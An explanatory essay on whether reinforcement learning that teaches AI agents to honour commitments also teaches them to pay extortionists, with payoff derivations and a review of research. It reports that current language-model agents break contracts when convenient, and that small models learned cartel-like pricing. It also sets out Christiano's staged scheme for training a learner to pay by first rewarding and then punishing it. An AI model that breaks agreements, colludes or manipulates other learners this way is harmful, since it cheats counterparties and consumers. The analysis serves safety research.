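# Does training AI agents to respond to visible commitments make them easier to extort?

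## What does it mean to train an agent to respond to commitments?

In game theory, a party makes a commitment when it binds itself to a future action so that others can count on it. An AI agent that buys, negotiates or schedules on someone's behalf will meet parties who make conditional commitments, such as "if you do this, I will do that". Many useful deals fall through unless the agent takes these commitments seriously. But someone who commits to wrecking a database unless the agent pays is also making a conditional commitment, and an agent that has learned to act on such commitments may pay.

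Developers commonly train agents to act by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for what follows, and shifts towards whatever paid. Its *policy* is its rule for acting in every situation, usually a set of probabilities: in state *s*, take action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*). After each try comes an *update*. One large family of methods, the one that Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and moves it part of the way towards the latest result. For a task with a single step:

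new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1 and an action with an estimate of 0 earns a reward of 10, its estimate rises to 1, and the agent then picks it more often. Instead of choosing actions based on estimates, policy gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises reward. Both kinds of update use the size of the reward, regardless of why the action earned it.

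### Leaders, followers and contracts

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. It is *visible* when the other party can see and verify it before acting. The committer is the agent that makes the commitment, and the target is the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change.

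The standard model of responding to commitments is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then moves. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) sets out two requirements: the leader cannot backtrack, and the follower sees the commitment before choosing. The follower then plays a *best response*, the action that gives it the highest payoff, taking the leader's strategy as fixed. If the leader has committed to *x*, action *j* is a best response when *u*(*x*, *j*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *j*′) for every alternative *j*′, where *u* is the follower's payoff. The leader anticipates this response when choosing *x*. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) writes the leader's problem as a search for the commitment whose best response gives the leader the highest payoff. A leader can therefore steer a follower that reliably best-responds by choosing what to commit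 to.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why anyone would want such a follower. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. Now suppose one player leads by making a commitment. If the leader commits to cooperate no matter what, the follower's best response is to defect and get 3. If the leader commits to do whatever the follower does, the follower gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Both players then get 2 instead of 1, but only because the follower responds to the commitment.

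Training an agent to respond to commitments means including the commitment in the agent's observations, having the committer carry it out, and rewarding the agent with the resulting payoff. If the training works, the agent learns a policy that maps commitments to actions. For example, it cooperates with a committer who will copy its action and defects against one who will cooperate regardless.

Real deals have the same structure as the textbook case, but they play out over time. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of a client who pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for over a year. Because the costs come well before the benefits, whoever goes first risks the other side not delivering. A promise alone is worth little, perhaps least of all from an AI agent, which its owner can start and delete at will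 and which may have no lasting reputation to protect. Wyse and colleagues let pairs of language-model agents write contracts in a board game where a player often needs the other's coloured chips to reach the goal. In one type of contract, the players agree on the squares for which each will supply the other's chips. Software transfers the chips automatically, and a player who cannot supply them has its score set to zero. They found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves can produce better cooperative outcomes than ordinary trading.

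A contract can also attach payments to actions. Suppose the two players in the dilemma above agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Cooperating now yields 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting yields 1, so the dilemma is gone. Tewolde and colleagues compared such contracts with three other arrangements (repeated play, reputation, and a mediator to whom players can hand their decision) across four social dilemmas and six language models. Without any of these arrangements, the models defected throughout. Among the capable models, contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Cooperation under the four arrangements rose further in a simulated population where the better-earning models spread. So the pressure to earn more favours cooperation when binding agreements are available, even though it undermines cooperation in the original game.

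Software agents may also be able to check each other's inner workings, which people mostly cannot do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, describes an AI that hands a negotiation to a subagent bound to instructions the other side can audit. Two such agents could each commit to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Related work covers agents that can read or simulate each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises one finding from this work, that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle but can also leave the players worse off by making new threats possible.

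Developers do not yet know how to train an agent that dependably makes, honours and acts on commitments. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that current language-model agents break contracts when doing so is convenient, and that it remains unclear how to train them not to. Researchers are still trying to build a dependable agent, which is a reason to ask now what else it would do.

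### Predictors

A *predictor* forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on that forecast before the agent acts, without any announcement. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it forecasts that the agent will take both.

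MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the predictor right 99% of the time. The argument for taking one box is that agents who do so then collect $990,000 on average, while agents who take both collect $11,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place or missing when the agent chooses, so the second box adds $1,000 either way. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He also points out that the predictor need not be very accurate for the two arguments to conflict. With these payoffs, one-boxers end up richer on average whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and ordinary statistics about people might achieve that. Neal favors taking both boxes in such realistic cases, but makes an exception for a predictor that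 simulates the chooser's thoughts, because the chooser then cannot tell whether it is the simulation. This exception may well be the normal case for AI systems, since, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, others can copy or inspect a program's code or weights.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the predictor's rule: it puts in the $1,000,000 if and only if it believes that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take just the one with the million. The predictor ignores what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. An agent looking at two full boxes would get an extra $1,000 by taking both, but an agent that would take both never sees two full boxes. It finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000.

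Three decision theories disagree about these cases. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Under *evidential decision theory*, it chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, it follows the policy that looked best from its prior beliefs, before it had observed anything about its situation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as behaving as if one had already made every commitment one would have wanted to make. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent takes two boxes and the other two agents take one. In the transparent version, the evidential agent also takes two, because it can see the money and its choice is no longer news about it. Only the updateless agent still takes one. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends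 a close relative of the updateless view, works through the transparent version and concludes that the causal and evidential agents end up poor. The theories also disagree about how to respond to threats.

Learning to respond to commitments is very different from learning to respond to predictors. Once a committer has bound itself, its rule is fixed and visible to the agent. The reward depends on the commitment and the action, so the agent can find the better action by trying each one a few times. With a predictor, the reward also depends on the agent's own policy, so the reward for each action changes as the agent learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning assumes this does not happen.

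Bell and colleagues put numbers on the difference. In their version of Newcomb's problem the full box is worth 10 and the sure box 5, and the predictor fills the first box with a probability equal to the agent's own probability *p* of taking one box. Then, on average:

- one box pays 10*p*,
- two boxes pay 10*p* + 5,
- the policy as a whole pays *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

The last line rises with *p*, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But in the first two lines, taking two boxes earns 5 more than taking one at every value of *p*. An agent that compares its estimates for the two actions will therefore keep moving towards taking two boxes, and its income will fall towards 5.

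Bell and colleagues also give the everyday example of a self-driving car that learns by trial and error to drive carefully. Once other drivers know that this make of car always gives way, they cut it off, and there are already reports of drivers bullying timid autonomous cars. The drivers in the example act on what they know of the car's policy, without announcing any commitment of their own. The two situations can overlap in practice, since a leader who studies a follower before deciding what to commit to is both committing and predicting.

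### A training method built on commitments

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement learning method built around commitments. At each step of the game, every agent proposes an action for itself. All agents then see the proposals, and each accepts or rejects the full set. If everyone accepts, the environment makes each agent carry out its proposed action; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. An agent therefore learns three things together: what to propose, when to accept, and how to act when there is no deal.

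The learning rule pushes an agent towards agreeing when the proposed joint action is worth more to it than playing without a deal. It also lets each agent work out how its proposals affect the others' willingness to agree, and adjust the proposals accordingly. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any player worse off than they would be without a deal.

They tested the method on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one defects alone. Their agents converged on mutual cooperation. The probabilities of proposing cooperation and of agreeing to it both went to 1, but the probability of cooperating without a deal went to 0. Agents trained independently by a standard algorithm settled on mutual defection, as did agents trained with a rival method that learns payments between players. In a harder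 game, where any single round that helps one player hurts the other, the agents learned to take turns when the method was extended to allow commitments over several rounds. In a public goods game with up to ten players, more than 99% of joint proposals won agreement.

The trained agents could also reject deals. When an agent had proposed to cooperate and its partner proposed to defect, the agent rejected the deal and defected. It would accept the reverse, a deal in which it defected and the partner cooperated. Zhu and colleagues present the refusal as robustness against malicious partners. That robustness is real but narrow, because a refusal in this game only returns both sides to ordinary play, and no player can bind itself without the others' consent. A malicious partner therefore cannot commit to making things worse for an agent that rejects its deal.

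### The extortionist's use of commitment

Outside such a game, nothing requires the target's consent. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", and ransomware is their plainest example. An attacker encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, but may take the money and keep the key. Say the files are worth 100 to the victim, the ransom is 30, and victims who pay get their files back one time in five. Paying then loses 10 on average, so a victim who can't recover the files any other way does better to give them up. If the attacker can bind itself to restore the files on payment, paying gains 70. The victim then does better to pay, which makes the attack worth launching.

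The victim's decision changes when the attacker commits to do something *for* the victim. Taken alone, this commitment looks like an offer, and it is part of an extortion only because of what the attacker did first. Roughly, a threat is a commitment to leave the target worse off than it would otherwise have been unless it complies, and an offer is a commitment to leave it better off if it complies, but the distinction depends heavily on what "otherwise" means.

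Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make more such commitments possible. An AI agent can itself bind its owner by carrying out complicated conditional instructions after the owner can no longer call it off. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. They mention coercion with AI-controlled weapons and automated blackmail campaigns among the possible uses. They add that a target might also use commitment to defend itself, as a government does when it refuses to negotiate with terrorists.

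An agent trained on contracts and conditional cooperation learns to consider what the other party has committed to do, then choose the action with the best outcome for itself. If the attacker is certain to hand over the key once paid, that action is to send the money. Does the training that makes an agent a good partner in contracts and cooperation also make it easier to extort?

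## Why would rewarding compliance also teach an agent to pay when threatened?

Suppose an agent meets two committers. One offers to pay the agent 30 for a job that costs it 10. Doing the job leaves the agent 20 better off, and ignoring the offer leaves it where it was. The other threatens to do 30 worth of damage unless the agent pays 10. Paying leaves the agent 10 worse off, and refusing leaves it 30 worse off.

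| | Comply | Don't comply | Gap | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Threat | −10 | −30 | 20 | −20 |

The agent would much rather get the offer than the threat. But once it has received either one, complying leaves it exactly 20 better off than not complying, and that difference drives learning.

Policy gradient methods usually score an action by its *advantage*. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) defines this in the standard way, as the value of the action minus the average value of the situation under the agent's current policy. Take an untrained agent that complies half the time. When it gets the offer, the average is 10, so complying has an advantage of +10 and ignoring the offer has −10. Under the threat, the average is −20, so paying has an advantage of −10 − (−20) = +10 and refusing has −10. The two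 updates are identical, so training makes the agent more likely to pay even though paying loses money.

Subtracting the average doesn't cause this. A learner that used raw rewards would lower the probability of whatever it tried under threat, since every outcome is negative, but it would penalize refusing three times as strongly as paying. On average, paying would still gain by the same amount as before. Value-based learners also learn to pay. Many choose by a *softmax* rule, in which the odds of one action over another depend only on the difference between their estimated values, divided by a "temperature" that sets how much the agent experiments. With accurate estimates and a temperature of 10, the agent does the job 88% of the time and pays the extortionist equally often.

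This all assumes that the agent meets threats in training. If it meets only offers, its response to a threat depends on which rule it learned from those offers. It may have learned to comply whenever complying beats not complying, in which case it will pay, or to comply only when doing so leaves it better off than it started. Under the second rule it will refuse, because paying leaves it at −10. Both rules earn full reward on the offers above.

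Ordinary tasks probably reward the same rule that leads an agent to pay when threatened. An agent that manages a house has to pay a plumber 10 to avoid 30 of water damage, which are the same payoffs as in the threat. An agent that refused every deal that left it with a loss would let the house flood.

### When paying attracts threats

A burst pipe doesn't depend on whether the householder would pay to fix it. A threat often does depend on the target, because an extortionist has little reason to threaten someone who won't pay. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays when threatened. Suppose that a threatener can forecast *p* and makes its threat with that same probability. In each round, then, the agent faces a threat with probability *p*, and if it does, it pays 10 with probability *p* and suffers 30 with probability 1 − *p*. Its average return is

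J(*p*) = −*p* × [10*p* + 30(1 − *p*)] = 20*p*² − 30*p*

An agent that never pays gets J(0) = 0, because nobody threatens it, while one that always pays gets J(1) = −10. The return is lowest at *p* = 0.75, where it is −11.25, because the agent pays often enough to attract plenty of threats and refuses often enough to suffer the damage from many of them.

To see what learning does, write the return as *q* × *V*, where *q* is the chance of a threat and *V* is the average outcome once a threat has arrived. Here *q* = *p* and *V* = 20*p* − 30. By the product rule,

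J′(*p*) = *q* × *V*′ + *q*′ × *V* = 20*p* + (20*p* − 30) = 40*p* − 30

The payment term, 20*p*, is there because the agent is threatened with probability *p* and, once threatened, does better by 20 if it pays than if it refuses. The attraction term, 20*p* − 30, is there because an agent that is readier to pay attracts more threats, and each threat leaves it 10 to 30 worse off.

| *p* | Return J | Payment term | Attraction term | Slope J′ |
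|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| 0.25 | −6.25 | 5 | −25 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| 0.75 | −11.25 | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −10.8 | 18 | −12 | 6 |
| 1 | −10 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

An update that treats threats as fixed contains only the payment term. At *p* = 0.5 that term is +10, while the true slope is −10, so the update moves *p* in the wrong direction. Repeated updates of this kind raise *p* to 1 from any starting point above 0, and the agent then loses 10 per round.

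Adding the attraction term helps only if the agent's probability of paying starts below 0.75, since the full slope is negative below that point and positive above it. An agent that starts at 0.9 will learn to pay every time, although it would lose nothing by never paying, because lowering the probability towards 0 makes its returns worse before they improve. A developer who trains an agent on offers and adds threats afterwards may well start above 0.75, as would happen with the softmax agent described earlier, which starts at 88%.

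A real extortionist's threat rate may also not rise smoothly with *p*. Suppose carrying out a threat costs the extortionist 5. Threatening is then profitable when 10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. If the extortionist always threatens above that point and never below it, the attraction term is zero everywhere except at one third, where the threat rate jumps. An agent at *p* = 0.5 that paid slightly less often would face just as many threats, so even the full slope points towards paying.

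### What standard learners settle on

Bell and colleagues, whose Newcomb example showed an agent drifting towards the worse policy, also proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable* in every situation the agent keeps encountering indefinitely. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, assuming that the agent follows that policy. The theorem requires that the agent come to choose the actions with the highest estimated rewards and that those estimates become accurate. Under these conditions, an agent that kept taking an inferior action would eventually learn that another action had a higher expected reward and switch.

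Once a threat has arrived, paying yields −10 and refusing yields −30, whatever the agent's policy. Refusing is therefore not ratifiable, meaning that even an agent that had decided to refuse would do better by paying. As a result, a value-based learner that keeps facing threats cannot settle on refusing.

However, an agent that reliably refuses may stop receiving threats, in which case the theorem doesn't determine how it would respond to one. For learners that stop exploring, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker result, that all the actions the final policy still takes must be equally good. A policy that always takes the same action trivially meets this condition, so an agent could end up always refusing. But learning to do so is difficult, because every threat the agent receives while it is still trying both actions gives it more evidence that paying turns out better than refusing. And if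 it keeps experimenting with payment, however rarely, a good forecaster will keep sending occasional threats.

Some learners never settle. In one problem that Bell and colleagues analyse, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits for it there, so whichever city the agent comes to favour becomes the worse choice. This reversal doesn't happen when an agent faces an extortionist, because paying is 20 better than refusing at every value of *p*.

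These theorems don't settle the question for policy gradient methods. The closest theory for those methods comes from performative reinforcement learning, which studies agents whose deployed policy changes their environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two goals a learner might have. A policy is performatively *stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it has produced, and performatively *optimal* if no other policy would earn more reward once the environment had reacted to that other policy.

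In the extortion example the two can come far apart. Say the agent pays half the time, so that threats arrive in half of all rounds. The best policy for that environment is to pay every time. Retraining on it takes the agent to *p* = 1, whereupon threats arrive in every round, and paying is still best. The agent has reached a stable policy that loses 10 per round, when the optimal policy loses nothing. (Never paying is technically stable too, because every policy earns 0 when there are no threats. But the slightest chance of a threat tips the balance towards paying.)

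Mandal and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining on the current environment converges to a stable policy, provided that the environment reacts mildly enough and the training objective includes a strong enough smoothing penalty. Small gradient steps, which are closer to what developers do, converge to the same policy under similar conditions. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, relaxes the assumption of mild reactions and lets the agent draw its policy at random from a mixture. But his definition of stability still evaluates each alternative policy in the environments that the current policies have produced, ignoring how that alternative would change them. If the agent currently pays, refusal scores very badly on this test, because the test counts all the damage from current threats but not the threats that refusal would stop.

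Two groups have tried to reach the optimal policy instead. Basu and colleagues add terms to the policy gradient that account for how the rewards and the environment's behaviour change with the policy. These terms generalise the attraction term. In their example, a bank's approval rate changes the credit scores of later applicants, and a bank that accounts for this earns more than one that ignores it. On standard test environments, their method earned significantly more reward than methods that aim for stability. Their guarantee is loose, though, because it allows a shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the *discount factor*, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. That shortfall equals the total discounted reward from earning 1 at every step forever, so an agent stuck at always paying might satisfy the guarantee.

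Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner try slightly altered policies and compare what each earns once the environment has responded. They prove that this reaches the optimal policy if the objective includes a bonus for acting randomly that outweighs the environment's reaction. In the extortion example, adding 10 times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) to J removes the trap above 0.75 and leaves a single peak near *p* = 0.06, so the agent ends up refusing about 94% of threats wherever training starts.

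That is encouraging, but the bonus has to be large relative to the stakes, and the agent still pays occasionally. Both groups also assume that the environment changes smoothly with the policy. Mandal points out that this assumption can fail when the other players switch between best responses, as the extortionist with a cut-off at one third does.

### Where the threats in training come from

The simplest training environment draws its threats at random. If a threat arrives in half of all rounds regardless of the agent's policy, the agent's return is 0.5 × (20*p* − 30), where *p* is the probability that it pays when threatened. The return rises from −15 for an agent that always refuses to −5 for one that always pays. Because paying doesn't attract more threats in this environment, it is the best policy, and any competent learner will learn it. A developer who writes threats into a fixed set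 of training scenarios creates the same environment, perhaps unintentionally. The harm appears after deployment, when extortionists discover that the agent pays.

If threateners react to the current policy, the return is J(*p*) and refusing is best. A learner that compares actions only after the threat has arrived will drift towards paying anyway. It can learn to refuse if its updates include the attraction term and it starts below 0.75. It can also learn this by comparing whole policies, since a stretch of always refusing earns 0 per round and a stretch of always paying earns −10. Bell and colleagues mention methods that estimate the value of an entire policy as a possible way to avoid the failures they describe, but they leave open how practical those methods are.

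*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a similar learner. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must test it repeatedly, and can keep rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises. This learner learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It would also learn to refuse to pay a predictor that threatens only when it predicts payment in that round, because a hypothesis that recommends refusal and promises a reward of 0 would always deliver that reward.

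An extortionist who is also learning is harder to deal with. When two of these learners play each other, Oesterheld and colleagues can guarantee only that each gets at least what it could secure against the worst the other might do. For the target, that is −10, which is what it gets by paying every time. The theory allows play to settle on almost constant payment or on no threats at all.

Threateners may also adapt slowly, for instance because they go by the agent's past record. Suppose the threat rate moves only 1% of the way towards the current *p* in each round, and an agent at *p* = 0.5 correctly measures how changing its policy affects that round's return. The payment term is still 10, but the attraction term has shrunk from −20 to −0.2. The slope is therefore +9.8, and the agent learns to pay. The slope would be negative only if the threateners made more than half of their adjustment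 in the same round.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies environments that depend on their own previous state as well as on the deployed policy. It gives conditions under which retraining still converges to a stable policy. In some of its algorithms, the learner keeps one policy in place for several rounds before retraining, so that the environment has time to adjust. Waiting gives the learner a more accurate estimate of how many threats its policy attracts, but if it then retrains as though that number were fixed, it will still pay when threatened. To learn the value of refusing, it would have to hold one policy until the threat rate settled, do the same with another, and compare the returns. If the threat rate closes 1% of the remaining gap each round, closing 95% of the original gap takes about 300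 rounds for each policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can do better if the later threats fall within the same training episode. Suppose that each payment of 10 brings an identical demand at the next step, while refusing loses 30 once and ends the demands. Paying forever then loses a discounted total of 10/(1 − γ), which is more than 30 whenever the discount factor γ is above two thirds. A standard learner would learn to refuse in that case, because the later demands result from its own earlier payment and the update can attribute those losses to that payment.

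### What the argument assumes

The payoff comparison and the derivation of J(*p*) are arithmetic, and the convergence results are theorems about particular kinds of learner. Predicting what real agents will do requires several further premises.

One condition for learning to pay is that the threatened damage lowers the agent's reward. The developer decides whether it does. For instance, if the reward counts only money spent and the threat is to leak someone's files, refusing doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training will favour it.

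The argument also assumes that threateners usually follow through. If they do with probability *c*, an agent that refuses loses 30*c* on average, and paying is better only when *c* is above one third. An agent trained on many empty threats would learn to refuse, at least when a threat resembles those. How often extortionists would follow through against AI agents is an empirical question, and may depend on how easily they can commit to doing it.

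The argument also assumes that training updates treat threats as given. For the standard methods, this follows from the formulas, so anyone who knows how an agent was trained can check it. But the formulas don't determine how the agent behaves at the start of training. An agent built on a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about blackmail and ransom, and may start out reluctant to pay. Only experiments can show whether rewarding compliance would wear down that reluctance.

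If developers train only on offers, the argument also depends on the agent carrying its habit of complying over to threats, which is an empirical question. The plumber example gives a reason to expect this, but an agent might well learn to treat a person who causes damage on purpose differently from a leaking pipe.

Finally, there have to be extortionists who can tell that the agent pays and gain by exploiting it. Hammond and colleagues warn that credible threats could encourage brinkmanship as well as extortion, with each side raising the risk of disaster to make the other give way. We don't know how common such extortionists will be, but they wouldn't need access to the agent's code. If carrying out a threat costs an extortionist 5, it profits from any agent that pays more than a third of the time. It can estimate that rate by making a few demands and counting the payments.

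## Can a learning agent be extorted without any stated threat?

In *Implicit extortion* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that someone can extort money from a learning agent without stating a threat, unlike the extortionists discussed so far. The manipulator hurts the target whenever it fails to do what the manipulator wants, even though this also does the manipulator some harm. The target learns that refusing tends to go badly and starts to comply.

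In his bluntest example, the manipulator asks the target for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack against it on any day it doesn't pay. A person would immediately recognise this as extortion, but a reinforcement learner may learn only that days when it pays go better than days when it doesn't.

Subtler versions could fool people too. Suppose that every time a company changes its product, a rival secretly runs a grassroots smear campaign. The campaign may look to the company exactly like customers who hate change. Christiano also imagines a social network that quietly adjusts the social feedback its users get, so that those who don't visit regularly feel worse off.

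None of these manipulators makes a visible commitment. The target learns the manipulator's rule from experience, so it can be vulnerable even if it never learned to respond to contracts or threats. It has to keep adapting while it deals with the manipulator, but that doesn't require changes to its weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents that adapt only to what they have seen so far in an episode are also vulnerable to extortion.

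### What it costs the manipulator

Once the target has learned to comply, it refuses only when it is exploring, which means trying an action other than the one it currently rates best. Christiano supposes that it does this 10% of the time, which he considers high for important decisions, and that each punishment costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150. Over ten demands for $100, the target pays nine times and refuses once. The manipulator collects $900, spends $500 on the punishment and keeps $400. The target loses $1,050, but paying is still its better option each time, because paying costs it $100 and refusing costs it $150.

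So the scheme makes money even though the manipulator spends more than three dollars for every dollar of damage. Christiano's general condition for a profit is

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε

where ε is the exploration rate. Payment efficiency is what the manipulator gains for each dollar that complying costs the target, which is 1 here. Destructive efficiency is the damage to the target for each dollar that the manipulator spends on punishment, here 150/500 = 0.3. The product, 0.3, is comfortably above 0.1.

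This condition is an approximation. To get the exact one, call the two efficiencies *a* and *d*, and let complying cost the target *c* and punishment cost it *h*. An average demand then earns the manipulator (1 − ε) × *a* × *c* and costs it ε × *h*/*d*. The manipulator wants *h* to be small, but it has to exceed *c*, because otherwise the target does better by refusing. If *h* is only just above *c*, the two cancel and the scheme is profitable when

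*a* × *d* > ε/(1 − ε)

At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.11, so Christiano's version is close to the exact condition. The two differ substantially when the target refuses often. Christiano thinks that payment efficiency is often about 1 and destructive efficiency often above 1, and concludes that extortion is then possible whatever the exploration rate. Under the exact condition, a product of 1 makes extortion possible only if the target refuses less than half the time.

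The manipulator in the example also punishes harder than it needs to. With damage of $150, it breaks even when the target refuses one demand in six. If it could reduce the damage to just over $100, at a cost to itself of about $333, it would break even when the target refuses 23% of demands. If it can't scale the attack down, it could get the same average damage and cost per refusal by punishing slightly more than two thirds of refusals at random.

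### Starting with rewards

All of this assumes the target already pays. If it pays only one time in ten, ten demands bring in $100 and cost the manipulator $4,500 in attacks. Christiano suggests a cheaper way to begin, by rewarding payment. The manipulator might return $20 for every $10 the target sends. Once the target sends money regularly, the manipulator lowers the return towards $10, and later phases in punishment for refusing while withdrawing the rest of the reward.

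Here is one way the switch could go, for a target that pays 90% of the time and a manipulator that spends $1 to do $1 of damage:

| Returned for each $10 | Damage for refusing | Target's result if it pays | Target's result if it refuses | Gap | Manipulator's average per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | +$10 | $0 | $10 | −$9 |
| $15 | $5 | +$5 | −$5 | $10 | −$5 |
| $5 | $15 | −$5 | −$15 | $10 | +$3 |
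| $0 | $20 | −$10 | −$20 | $10 | +$7 |

Paying is $10 better than refusing at every stage, so training never pushes the target away from paying, even as its average result falls from a $9 gain per demand to an $11 loss. Its past rewards contain evidence of this decline, but that evidence doesn't affect the update, which compares paying with refusing under current conditions, and both have become worse by the same amount. A person watching the agent's accounts might well notice the decline.

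The manipulator has to make the switch gradually, though. A value-based learner that pays 90% of the time updates its estimate for paying nine times as often as its estimate for refusing. If the reward disappears too quickly, paying may start to look worse than refusing before the target has learned about the punishment.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) describes a program that arrived at the same sequence while pursuing a benign goal. Its "planning agent" gives extra rewards and punishments to two learners in a prisoner's dilemma. It predicts how each learner will update and tries to raise their combined payoff, with a small penalty for intervening. At first it rewarded cooperation, which takes less total intervention than punishing defection as long as cooperation is the rarer action. Once the learners usually cooperated, it stopped rewarding them and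 relied on punishing defection. The total it handed out in rewards and punishments then fell towards zero. After 4,000 rounds the probability of mutual cooperation was 98.7%, compared with 0.004% without the planner.

The planner was designed to help the learners, but their updates depended only on their payoffs, so a planner designed to extort them could presumably train them in the same way. Its task would probably be harder than this planner's, which had access to the learners' internal parameters and could calculate exactly what each policy was worth. When the planner had to estimate those values from samples of play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3%, and the average intervention was over four times as large. The planner also had to keep intervening, because mutual cooperation fell to 0.48% when Baumann and colleagues switched it off and let the learners continue learning.

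### Why the learner doesn't catch on

Christiano argues that an agent that builds a model of its world and plans with it is no safer than one that learns by trial and error. Such an agent would correctly learn that withholding payment leads to a cyberattack, and would plan to pay. He traces the weakness to the very general procedure of learning from experience what causes what, without necessarily understanding why, and acting on it. Organisations do this whenever they drop a practice because it has always worked out badly. An agent can't simply give the procedure up, because it can learn too many things only by experiment, and its competitors would keep using it.

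The agent misses that each payment attracts further demands from manipulators who judge it by its past record. This is an ordinary causal effect, and even a causal decision theorist would try to avoid it. But the demands may take a long time to come, and Christiano argues that this delay is longer than the period over which a reinforcement learner adjusts its policy.

Suppose training credits each action with the rewards that follow it in a 16-period episode, with a discount factor of 0.9. An attack in the period after a refusal then counts at 90% of its full damage, but losses to a new extortionist who appears 20 periods after a payment don't count at all, because the episode has ended by then.

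A better decision theory helps only if the agent recognises the extortion. An updateless agent can take into account that a policy of giving in invites punishment, whether or not the punishment is announced, but only if it knows that somebody is reacting to its policy. If the company in Christiano's example mistakes the smear campaign for its customers' honest opinion, it will stop changing its product whichever decision theory it follows. Christiano similarly says that people's vindictiveness protects them against this kind of extortion when they notice it.

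One commenter on the post thought the core problem was that basic reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish agents from the rest of the environment. It reasons the same way about rain from clouds and water balloons from a boy. Someone who replied questioned whether agents need special treatment, and blamed the learner's failure to consider what its policy would lead to. These explanations suggest different fixes, but either way the agent needs some evidence that somebody is causing the harm in response to its refusals, to make it stop refusing.

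Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, was unsure that the problem needed solving. If a target can detect implicit extortion, it can take steps against it, so a successful manipulator would have to be very capable and know how to stay hidden. He suggested that such adversaries might not exist. This is a good reason for optimism about agents that act on what they detect. A plain reinforcement learner doesn't, so the daily request for $100 could work on it without any concealment, and its developers would have to detect the extortion themselves.

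### Punishment without a warning in a pricing game

Another commenter proposed testing the idea in a simple grid world, where the target could lose 10 to give the manipulator 100, and the manipulator could make them both lose 100. Tran and Yu (2026) ran a fairly similar experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, training small language models to set prices against a scripted rival in a simulated market. The rival started at the monopoly price and then copied the model's price from the previous period, so a model that undercut it won customers for one period before the rival matched the cut.

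Models trained on current and future profits learned not to undercut, and their prices ended at 1.01 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Models trained only on the current period's profit ended at 0.02, because the punishment came one period too late to affect their training. An agent that does not account for the long-run cost of paying may therefore be safe from a manipulator whose punishment comes late.

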